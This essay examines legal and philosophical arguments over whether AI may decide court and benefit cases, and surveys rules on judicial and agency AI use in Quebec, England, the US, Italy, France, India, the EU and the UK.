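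In her invented case, a driverless car is speeding out of control towards a crowded junction. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and swerves it into a cyclist named Primo, which saves the crowd. Primo sues. The judge is considering two theories of his job. Under one, the law must not let people use someone's body as a mere means to save others without paying damages, so Primo should win. Under the other, saving the public is a complete defence, so Turner should win. The judge thinks the theories are equally likely to be correct, and under each, the other's result is an obvious and serious wrong. Since he has no reason to prefer either theory, he can rationally flip a coin. He does, and Turner wins.

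The conscientious judge should then publish the legal argument for Turner without mentioning the coin toss. Under both theories, the case has a clear answer, so an opinion that admitted to a coin toss would be wrong under either one, while an ordinary opinion for Turner has an even chance of being right. Cox says the same problem arises when a judge leans towards one theory or uses a more sophisticated method than a coin.

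Cox's coin example weakens the demand that an opinion state the judge's real reasons. It is less of a problem for Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who asks only that some legal or moral reason play a part in the decision, because the coin picked between two rulings that the judge had already worked out by legal reasoning. The example also requires a judge who is certain that the case is easy but has no idea which ruling is right. A judge who is torn may more often think that the case is hard, and can say so. Cox accepts that judges sometimes disclose their doubts, though doing so has drawbacks.

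### Individual attention

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, and the researcher Hideyuki Matsumi focus more on what a judge notices than on what a judge writes. They accept that people often decide badly, but they deny that software makes the same kind of decision with the bias removed.

Software needs data, so details that are hard to record tend to be left out. A college that looked only at grades and test scores would treat applicants very consistently, but it might also want to make an exception for someone with unusual experience and to admit a varied class. Solove and Matsumi think machines are good at consistency but do poorly when the right thing is to be inconsistent. They also follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in treating emotion as part of moral reasoning, a way of noticing what is valuable. On this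 view, a judge who feels pity for a defendant may have noticed something relevant to the sentence.

Often there is also no correct answer for software to find. Whether a defendant committed the crime is a question of fact, but the right length for his sentence depends on what punishment is for. A forecast that he will reoffend can't settle how much the forecast should count. The sentence may also change his chance of reoffending, because prison could give him an education or introduce him to worse criminals.

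The complaint about lost details, like Pasquale's examples, has less force against language models. Solove and Matsumi's point about sentencing still holds, because no one can learn what punishment is for by reading more of the file.

Individual attention can rescue people from automated errors. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, retells her story in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), drawing on a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. He finds it troubling but asks whether such cases justify a general right to have a human decide. He considers decisions that agencies and courts make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare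 and bail, and leaves out many of the matters that now go to trial.

Huq considers four possible grounds for the right and thinks none is sufficient. Cary Coglianese (2024), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes several of Huq's answers approvingly in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review.

Huq thinks people decide more accurately than software only in some areas, and that this advantage may not last. Software often produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Engineers can also, in principle, correct its bias mathematically, which they can't do with an official's bias.

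A person may have an interest in being heard and in receiving an explanation. Huq replies that the state often acts without explaining itself, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. He adds that a defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. He also doesn't accept that human decisions always respect dignity more than a machine's. A claimant may feel humiliated when a powerful stranger examines her failings, perhaps in public, and may come to dislike her. A machine doesn't judge her in that way. He suspects that the wish for human contact is partly habit, and that today's children may not share it.

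In a passage that Cox quotes, Huq argues that a machine's decisions rest on judgments people made earlier, when they built the system. The machine may seem to sort people into groups without reasoning about any of them, but Huq calls this lack of reasoned judgment "something of an optical illusion". He thinks the dispute is really about when human judgment should come in.

Automated decisions may also harm people other than the person concerned, but Huq again finds no general case here for having a human decide. He thinks that when a tool is flawed, people are owed a better tool rather than a return to unreliable officials.

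Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people it gives a 20 percent risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's answers show only that a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee accuracy, reasons or respect. If the remedy for a bad machine is a better machine, the remedy for a rushed and humiliating hearing could equally be a better hearing. His alternative would also do little for Taylor. In another passage that Cox quotes, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban read Huq as saying that people would challenge the calibration of the whole system rather than their own results. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong about thousands of people, and Taylor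 needed somebody to reopen her file.

Huq also makes a potentially large exception for decisions that involve ethical questions. Solove and Matsumi quote his view that machines are not yet suited to making them. Cox thinks this exception is harder to defend now that language models can imitate moral reasoning.

### Who controls an AI court

*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* raises the worry that a government might find it easier to control a court run by software, even if that court treated everyone fairly. The paper is still broadly favourable to AI in courts. It argues that well-designed software could discriminate less than judges do and could show the public a policy's trade-offs, such as how many more people a state could release before trial without more crime.

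If software advanced enough to do all of a judge's work replaced human judges, the author expects that the courts would lose democratic legitimacy. Legislators could use that loss to justify more and more specific laws, leaving the software little discretion. When a ruling was unpopular, voters would blame legislators for drafting the law badly or choosing a biased system. Even parties that valued independent courts would then feel pressure to tighten their control. Independent courts help protect minorities from majorities, and the author fears that an AI judiciary could contribute to "digital authoritarianism."

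The article also discusses the legal scholar Michaels, who fears that without human judges the wider community of lawyers would shrink, leaving few people to notice when a government abused its power. The author replies that public attention might shift from sensational cases to the laws, which could be an improvement. That seems optimistic, because somebody still has to notice when a particular ruling departs from the law.

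All of this is a forecast, and the author calls the outcome highly uncertain. It leaves open how much of the danger comes from AI and how much from whoever controls it. Two courts could use identical software under different control. In one, the justice ministry owns the model and can retrain it whenever the government loses a case. In the other, an independent judicial council owns it, publishes every version and consults openly before changing it. The first arrangement gives the ministry a dangerous new power, while the second looks much safer.

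Governments can bend human courts too, by packing them or threatening judges, but they have to win over, frighten or replace many people, any of whom may refuse or talk to a newspaper. A ministry that controlled a single model could change every future ruling with one update, without needing anyone in the courtroom to agree. So control matters most, but software could make it much easier. The loss of legitimacy is a separate problem that could weaken even the council's court, because it doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions.

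The argument has less force in benefits agencies, whose referees don't have a judge's independence to lose.

### The better decider

Coglianese concludes from Huq's work that if machines do better on the things that matter, people shouldn't have a right to something worse merely because a human provides it. He mentions eBay, whose automated tool resolves disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. He thinks people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. But people whose benefits have stopped usually can't go elsewhere, as eBay customers can.

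In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that the law should already be moving toward a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people. In some cases she would forbid human intervention. Aviation already has a rule of this kind, which allows aircraft to fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on.

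Lobel objects that lawmakers compare AI with perfection rather than with the people it would replace. She would compare the two on performance, how many people each can serve, how opaque each is, how easily their failures can be traced, how well they learn, and who is liable for the damage. Refusing a better machine also harms people. Huq reports that residents pressured Flint, Michigan, into giving up a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who took over the decisions found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

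Lobel speaks of "agreed upon goals" when she describes where automation should be compulsory. Detecting defective pipes and preventing aircraft collisions are such goals, but sentencing has few of them. She writes that the evidence on tools such as COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, shows that they reduce racial bias overall. According to *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, COMPAS had worse effects for people of colour than for white people. Both statements could be true if the disparity were even greater under unaided judges. But people would still have to agree on what fairness requires before they could say whether the tool or the unaided judge was better.

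Cox's second argument starts from this difficulty. In an earlier summary of her article, she writes that automation usually settles in advance much of what should rationally stay open. Designers have to give the system an objective, and if they aren't sure which one is right, the usual advice is to pick one. She thinks this is a mistake, partly because it ignores what is at stake.

Suppose now that the invented cook really did quit, to nurse his dying mother, and that the law pays people who leave work for good cause. The software's designer is 60 percent sure that family duties shouldn't count as good cause. If she builds in that view, the software will refuse everyone in the cook's position. But she may believe that wrongly refusing him would be a much worse mistake than wrongly paying him. Then she has good reason to pay him, even though she thinks he probably doesn't qualify.

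A careful designer could build that reasoning into the software too. Cox asks the deeper question of whether anyone should settle the matter once for thousands of cases or let officials settle it case by case. She calls this the "scope of choice" and doesn't claim a general answer. For driverless cars she favours settling it in advance, because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. But she thinks courts may exist precisely to confront hard cases. An appeal can expose a disagreement between two referees about the cook, but software that treats all such claims alike may never show that there was anything to disagree about.

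A good reply is that legislators settle moral questions in advance whenever they pass a law, and people often want them to. Huq regards judgments written into software as a safeguard against arbitrary officials. Cox notes that engineers are working on systems that are uncertain about their own objectives and might answer "I don't know". Such a system could pass the cook's case to a person. Her argument is therefore strongest against software that pursues a fixed objective on questions where people reasonably disagree, and it is not a reason to have people do routine arithmetic, such as adding up a claimant's savings.

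### When the errors share a cause

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as an error, the option with fewer errors isn't always safer. In a hypothetical example, an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year, and all its errors are wrongful refusals. Officials wrongly refuse 12 percent of claims, and software wrongly refuses 8 percent. One in five wrongly refused people appeals, and three in four of those appeals succeed, so appeals correct 15 percent of the errors.

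Officials wrongly refuse 1,200 people a year. Of these, 240 appeal and 180 win, which leaves 1,020 errors uncorrected. The software wrongly refuses 800, of whom 160 appeal and 120 win, leaving 680 uncorrected. Switching to software would spare 340 people a year from an uncorrected refusal.

This calculation treats the software's errors as unrelated. Suppose instead that all 800 come from one misread rule about irregular earnings. The first successful appeal might expose the fault, and the agency could then search its records and pay everyone affected. No errors would remain, although some people would have waited months for their money. A successful appeal against one official's oversight wouldn't lead to the correction of officials' other wrongful refusals, because those cases went wrong for different reasons.

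Now suppose the agency denies the fault and defends the software for four years, and no appeal succeeds in that time. All 800 errors then go uncorrected each year.

| Decider | Wrongful refusals a year | Corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 1,200 | 180 | 1,020 |
| Software, unrelated errors | 800 | 120 | 680 |
| Software, one cause, found and reversed | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Software, one cause, defended by the agency | 800 | 0 | 800 |

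The software still leaves fewer errors than the officials do, 3,200 against 4,080 over the four years. But if the same 10,000 people claim every year and their circumstances don't change, the software wrongly refuses the same 800 each time. Officials who made unrelated errors at a rate of 12 percent would wrongly refuse only about two people in every one of the four years, even before any appeals (10,000 × 0.12⁴). Someone who loses one year's benefits may be able to borrow from relatives, but after four years many would have lost their homes. Solove and Matsumi similarly think that bias does less harm when it is inconsistent.

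Real officials' errors are not fully independent, since a misleading manual or a shared prejudice can affect a whole office. The software's 8 percent error rate is also less certain than it looks. If its testers had misread the earnings rule in the same way as its programmers, they would have marked all 800 refusals as correct and reported no errors.

Whether the agency reverses the errors or defends them may depend on its incentives. When an official's mistake comes to light, the agency owes one person money, but if it admits that the software applied the rule wrongly, it owes 800 people at once, and more for every year it has waited.

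## What the law requires of decisions by courts

Huq and Lobel would let software decide wherever it decides better. Legislators and chief judges have been more cautious about courts, and they generally write their rules assuming that a judge will give the ruling. The rules differ in how much of the work a machine may do. A rule can reserve to the judge the outcome, the assessment of the evidence, the reasons, or even the wording.

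Suppose a judge has already concluded that "the notice came a day late, so the eviction fails," and wants AI to put the events in order, write up her reasons and correct her grammar. Quebec's guidelines would let her use AI for at most the timeline, while Italian law would probably allow all three uses.

### Quebec's strict guidelines

The heads of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts signed the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* on 31 August 2026. The guidelines advise judges against using generative AI for anything that directly involves the power to decide, which covers legal reasoning, characterising the facts, weighing evidence and credibility, determining who wins, and drafting any part of the reasons. They also advise against using AI to find outside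 information that could affect the ruling if the parties have had no chance to argue about it.

The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's press release *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) confirms that the guidelines on judges' use of generative AI are recommendations. One passage of the guidelines nonetheless reads like a ban. Under it, a judge must not use AI if doing so would determine the outcome, interpret disputed facts or formulate the reasons.

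Judges may ask AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, except draft judgments. The permission presumably covers letters, speeches and administrative notes. So the eviction judge can't use AI even to check the grammar of her draft ruling, although a grammar check would not affect who authored it.

Concern about confidentiality probably explains this better than concern about authorship does. The guidelines tell judges not to give an AI tool their draft judgments, their notes on a pending case or any legally protected information. When the chief judges signed the guidelines, no court had a secure generative AI tool approved for its judges. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework*, written for a pilot project, had already allowed for tools that support judges but ruled out any that automate legal reasoning. The chief judges expect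 to revise the guidelines if secure tools become available, and a later version could allow grammar checks while still leaving decisions to judges.

The guidelines also allow a judge to use AI to build a chronology from facts she has already identified, to find passages in a particular document, or to summarise testimony in a strictly descriptive way, reporting what someone said and in what order. Only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible.

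That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Suppose a tenant testified for forty minutes and the software's summary takes up one page. The software had to treat some of her testimony as less important than the rest. If it dropped her remark that the landlord's agent had told her to ignore the notice, it made a judgment about relevance, whatever its instructions were. The guidelines try to address this by having the judge check everything against the recording, transcript or original document. They also acknowledge that this checking can cancel out the time saved, and Nevada's estimates suggest that it does for easy benefit appeals.

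An optional checklist at the end of the guidelines includes questions about whether the judge worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool, and whether she kept a record of having done so. A judge who follows that advice at least has a chance to find that her opinion "will not write". But the checklist has no legal force.

### Guidance in England and the United States

Judges in England and Wales have more freedom. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes them personally responsible for whatever appears in their name and tells them to always read the underlying documents. It accepts AI summaries if the judge takes care to ensure they are accurate. It advises against using AI for legal research that the judge can't verify. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because "the current public AI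 chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

That remark is about the chatbots of 2025, and it carries less weight as models improve. Quebec's chief judges object on principle. They hold that judging is an exclusively human act and that software has no judgment, no conscience and no accountability, so a better model would not change their minds.

In October 2026 the English judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, mainly to guide the senior judges and officials who choose and test the tools. The statement comes closer to Quebec's position. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the rule that the responsible judge must review,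 verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, with web access switched off and the data kept in the UK.

Neither document expressly forbids the eviction judge from having an approved tool write up reasons she has already formed. The case is harder if she starts with the tool's reasons, checks every fact and finds that she agrees. She has reviewed, verified and approved the output, but the tool has arguably displaced her reasoning, because she never had to produce any. The pilots so far have mostly avoided this problem by testing lower-risk tasks such as transcription, redaction and building chronologies.

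The English guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff, whereas Quebec's addresses judges. The difference matters because clerks may write most of an opinion, as Re observed of American courts. If a clerk drafts the reasons with a chatbot and the judge signs them, a rule about the judge's own use of AI may not apply. A survey by Canadian Lawyer found only three courts that said they had rules on law clerks' use of generative AI, while 21 had guidelines for lawyers and litigants.

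In the United States, the federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI, and leaves individual courts to set their own policies. California has a binding court rule on generative AI, but it covers only court staff and judges' work outside adjudication. A separate state standard for adjudication is advisory.

Four judges and a law professor have also written a guide for American judges and their chambers, described in eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026). The guide is not binding either, but it builds on the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct. States have adopted versions of that code, so a judge who handed a case over to software could face discipline under the state's version even if no rule mentions AI.

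### Statutes that bind judges

Italy's statute is the broadest. Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling. This covers nearly everything that goes into a judge's reasons, but not the writing of them. The eviction judge has made all the decisions the article reserves to her, so she seems free to delegate the drafting. An Italian judge who adopted a machine's view of the evidence would break the law, whereas a judge in Quebec would only depart from a recommendation.

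France has had a narrower rule since 1978, now in article 47 of its data protection law. When a decision involves assessing someone's conduct, a court can't base it on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A French court therefore couldn't base a sentence on a score like COMPAS. The rule hardly affects the eviction case, because a program that compares two dates doesn't evaluate anyone's personality. It is less clear how the rule applies to a judge who reads a score and then gives other reasons for the sentence.

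Virginia's HB 1642, in force since 1 July 2025, applies only to criminal justice. It requires the judicial officer or other person responsible to make decisions on matters such as pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and it prohibits making them without the involvement of a human decision-maker. Courts may still consult risk scores, though a defendant can raise any objection to them that the law otherwise permits. The involvement requirement is easy to meet, because a judge who glances at a recommendation and follows it has been involved, even if she has not weighed the case.

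India may adopt a more general prohibition. Bakshi (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* that the Supreme Court published draft regulations in June 2026 that would prohibit using AI to reach decisions. The draft is open for comment and is not binding. The ban could be narrow or very broad, depending on whether a judge who reads an AI analysis before deciding counts as having used AI to reach her decision.

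### How the EU regulates the tools

The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates the software that courts use, and leaves the conduct of judges to national law. Its list of high-risk AI systems, in Annex III (SpringLex, 2024), includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. A court may use a high-risk system, but the provider and the court then take on duties that include testing, documentation and human oversight.

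The Act's plainest statement about who should judge is in recital 61 of its preamble: "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts to interpret EU legislation but don't create duties by themselves, so a litigant probably couldn't overturn a ruling by citing this one alone.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that reads the file and drafts a judgment is high-risk, even in small claims, as is software that analyzes the facts and suggests how precedents apply to them. An ordinary legal search engine or transcription tool is not high-risk, though a transcription tool that also picks out the key arguments might be. The Commission and Quebec's chief judges thus make a similar distinction between selecting what matters and other tasks.

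The classification depends largely on whether the judge or the software writes first. If the eviction judge writes her ruling and then has software improve the style, the software is exempt from the high-risk duties because it only improves work a person has already completed. The same exemption covers a tool that compares her finished draft with the file and points out factual questions she has not addressed, provided it doesn't suggest the answers. If the software writes the first draft and she improves it, the software is high-risk. The Act therefore makes compliance easier for courts whose judges write first, but it doesn't require any judge to do so. Quebec would forbid even the check for gaps, because the judge would have to give the tool her draft.

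These examples come from a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) add that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose for a system. That test fits a product sold to courts for drafting judgments better than it fits a general chatbot that a judge chooses to use for the same job.

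The duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Older systems have longer to comply. If a court installs a drafting tool in January 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the tool need not comply until 2 August 2030, assuming that courts count as public authorities. A court that installs a newly released tool in January 2028 must comply at once.

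### Breach and disclosure

Neither Quebec's guidelines nor England's guidance sets a penalty for a judge who ignores it. The judge remains responsible for the ruling and can't blame the tool, but a party who objects has to appeal or file a judicial complaint in the ordinary way.

A Quebec case shows when those routes are likely to work. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), the Cour supérieure du Québec reviewed the decision of an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose award binds the parties. According to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), legal sources that did not exist were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. The court set the award aside and offered guidance that extends to judicial decisions. Because the case concerned an arbitrator, it is still unclear how an appeal court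 would apply that guidance to a judge.

The invented sources revealed that the arbitrator had relied on AI. An appeal is much less likely to uncover that a judge let AI decide a case if the judge then checked its work carefully, but Quebec's guidelines advise against letting AI decide even then.

Providers of AI systems and the bodies that use them can face fines and other penalties under national law for breaching the AI Act, though each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. No rule in the Act cancels a judgment because the court's software breached the Act, so the losing party would need a ground in national law to challenge the judgment.

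Litigants often have no right to know that a judge used AI. English judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and the guidance treats AI as a possible tool for such work. Quebec's guidelines contain no duty to tell the parties. The checklist only has judges consider whether a "hypothetical" disclosure of their AI use would damage public confidence.

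There is a reasonable argument for this silence. Judges don't announce which paragraphs a clerk wrote, and a judge who has formed her own reasons may see no more need to say that software tidied up the wording. A duty to disclose would also be hard to obey. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024) note that some judges may be using generative AI without realising it, because it is becoming a standard feature of many programs. If every ruling carried a notice that AI might have helped, litigants would learn very little from it.

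A litigant who doesn't know that software drafted the reasons can't tell whether to look for the mistakes that software tends to make, and can't object that the judge let the software decide. Requiring a judge to disclose AI only if she used it to propose a result, assess evidence or draft reasons would avoid most of the practical difficulty of a broader duty. She wouldn't have to disclose spelling correction, and she is unlikely to have a machine draft her reasons without realising it.

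The AI Act moves partly in this direction. Once the postponed duties apply, article 26 will require a court that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people to tell them so. Article 86 gives anyone adversely affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. The EU didn't postpone article 86, but it did postpone the high-risk classification on which the article depends, so litigants will probably get little from it before December 2027. If the eviction judge's software only polishes her finished ruling, neither article will help the landlord find out, because the software isn't high-risk.

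Consumers who settle disputes outside court have clearer rights. According to the European Commission, the EU's 2025 amendments to its directive on consumer dispute resolution require that the parties be told when automated means are used in the decision-making, and allow them to ask for a person to review the outcome.

Even a litigant with a right to notice may struggle to discover how a judge used the tool. A log could show that the software produced a draft at 10:02 and that the judge signed it unchanged at 10:04, which would be strong evidence that she didn't author it. But if she signed it after three hours, the log couldn't show what she was thinking in that time. Quebec's checklist suggests that judges keep a record of their earlier analysis. That record would help answer the question, but the secrecy of judges' deliberations would presumably keep it from the parties. Like Phillips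 in Nevada, they would have to infer what happened from oddities in the text.

### Human, licensed or author

Under most of the rules, a human should decide. The rules differ on authorship, and none of them requires a professional licence.

| Rule | Legal force | Reserved to the judge | Human? | Licensed? | Author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Recommendations, signed August 2026 | Outcome, evidence, reasons and the wording of judgments | Yes | No | Yes, including the writing |
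| England and Wales | Guidance of 2025 and statement of 2026 | Outcome, evidence and reasoning | Yes | No | Largely, though AI may help with drafting |
| US federal interim guidance | Guidance, July 2025 | Core judicial functions, including deciding cases | Yes | No | In part |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Binding since October 2025 | Outcome, evidence and interpretation of the law | Yes | No | Yes, but not the writing |
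| France, article 47 | Binding | Judgments of conduct, against automated personality profiling only | In part | No | No |
| Virginia, HB 1642 | Binding since July 2025, criminal justice only | Outcome, with a human involved | Yes | No | No |
| India | Draft, June 2026 | Outcome | Yes | No | At least the result |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with duties on court tools from December 2027 | Final decision, in a recital only | Yes, in the recital | No | No, though it favours judges who write first |

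The binding rules tend to protect less of the judge's work than the guidance does, with Italy as the main exception. This may be partly because a chief judge can advise colleagues to form their own reasons without having to prove whether they did. A legislator who made that a legal duty would have to give courts a way to enforce it.

Whether a judge has a licence depends on older law about who may be a judge. In California, a rule that reserves decisions to judges in effect reserves them to professionals, but in North Carolina it would also protect the authority of lay magistrates. A lay magistrate who misread the eviction statute would satisfy even Quebec's guidelines if she wrote the ruling without help.

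## What the law requires of automated decisions by government agencies

Agencies decide far more cases than courts do, and legislators have been more willing to let software decide agency cases on its own. Rules for courts mostly specify which parts of the work a judge must do herself, while rules for agencies mostly specify when a case can be decided without any human considering it and what the person affected can demand afterwards. The effect of the agency rules therefore depends heavily on how much an official must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

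Before any appeal, software compares the hotel cook's claim form with his employer's report, classifies him as having quit, and drafts a refusal. A claims officer opens the draft and approves it eight seconds later. Whether the agency has acted lawfully depends on where the cook lives, and sometimes on whether the agency passes off the officer's approval as a human decision.

### A ban with exceptions in the European Union

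Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone unemployment benefit clearly has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A benefit isn't a contract, and a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent, so an agency usually needs a law that authorises it to automate the decision.

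France lets agencies make fully automated decisions about individuals, but not from sensitive data such as health records, and not when ruling on an administrative appeal. Each decision must state that an algorithm produced it, or it is void. France's Constitutional Council added in 2018 that the agency must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result. An agency therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control.

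Under European regulators' joint guidelines of 2018, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely approves the software's output. The oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case about Uber, which had cut off drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company hadn't shown their role was much more than symbolic.

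In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice closed another way of avoiding Article 22. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, and the bank would have to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

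The UK Home Office defended its visa tool in much the same way, saying it only allocated applications. In the EU, that defence would now be hard to sustain if caseworkers nearly always followed the tool's rating. It is less certain how the court would treat an agency whose own software drafts a refusal for its own officer, because SCHUFA involved two separate businesses and a contract. The court's reasoning still seems to apply, since an officer who decides in eight seconds can't be relying on much except the draft. But the court set no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on an automated result. If officers overturn three drafts in a hundred, they may be approving the rest without reading them, or the rest may be correct.

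In February 2025 the same court ruled on how automated decisions must be explained, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a technical account of every step is enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

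This would help the cook see what to dispute. He might learn that the software used the employer's form, and that he would have been paid if the manager had ticked "dismissed". It wouldn't satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi, because knowing what would have changed a result is different from having a reason to accept it.

Article 22 does not require a human author. Where the contract or consent exception applies, people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Laws that authorise automation must include their own suitable safeguards. A person therefore usually reviews a decision only after the software has made it, and only if someone asks. In the earlier hypothetical, software wrongly refused 800 people a year and 160 of them appealed. Under such a system, a person might never look at the other 640 cases.

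The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new version would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, restored the old structure. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that preserves both the prohibition and the article's "rights-based nature".

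The Commission's idea would survive mainly as a clarification about contracts. Under a draft negotiating mandate from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a business could automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it. This matters a good deal to lenders but very little to benefit agencies, which don't use the contract exception. The governments settled their position in October, but negotiations with the European Parliament had not begun when Duball reported on them in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* on 23 November 2026. The commissioner responsible hoped that Parliament would settle its own position in early 2027, and the original wording remains the law until the two sides agree.

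### What the AI Act adds for agencies

The AI Act treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The provider must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and override or stop it. The agency must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Before first using the system, the agency must also assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights. Claimants have the same right as litigants to an explanation, which must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

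The competence requirement comes closer to demanding a qualified official than anything in the GDPR, but the agency judges the competence of its own staff. The Act also requires only that the reviewer be able to override the system, not that she weigh the case herself. Suppose the claims officer has completed the training and has a working "reject" button, but her manager's quota leaves her eight seconds a file. She could argue that the agency hasn't given her the support the Act requires, and the agency could point to the training certificate and the button in its defense.

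As with court software, these duties apply only from December 2027. They will not cover the simplest programs, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote. A program that refuses everyone with savings above a limit is therefore exempt, although the GDPR still covers it. This gap is significant because Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from benefit claimants, used simple arithmetic.

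### Permission with safeguards in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets organisations make most kinds of significant decision by software alone if they tell the person affected about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. These rules took effect in February 2026.

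The law is stricter about decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as health records. Software may make these decisions alone only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides for it and there is a substantial public interest. So the cook's refusal falls under the permissive rule, while a refusal of the warehouse worker's disability benefit falls under the strict one. Even the strict rule may allow software alone to refuse her benefit, because the *Social Security Act 1998* already lets a computer make benefit decisions, and the government could argue that paying benefits correctly is a substantial public interest.

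Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The officer's eight seconds almost certainly don't count as meaningful involvement. Before the change, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had told organisations that reviewers must weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to go against it. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a note by the law firm Kennedys, said the regulator planned to publish updated guidance in spring 2026.

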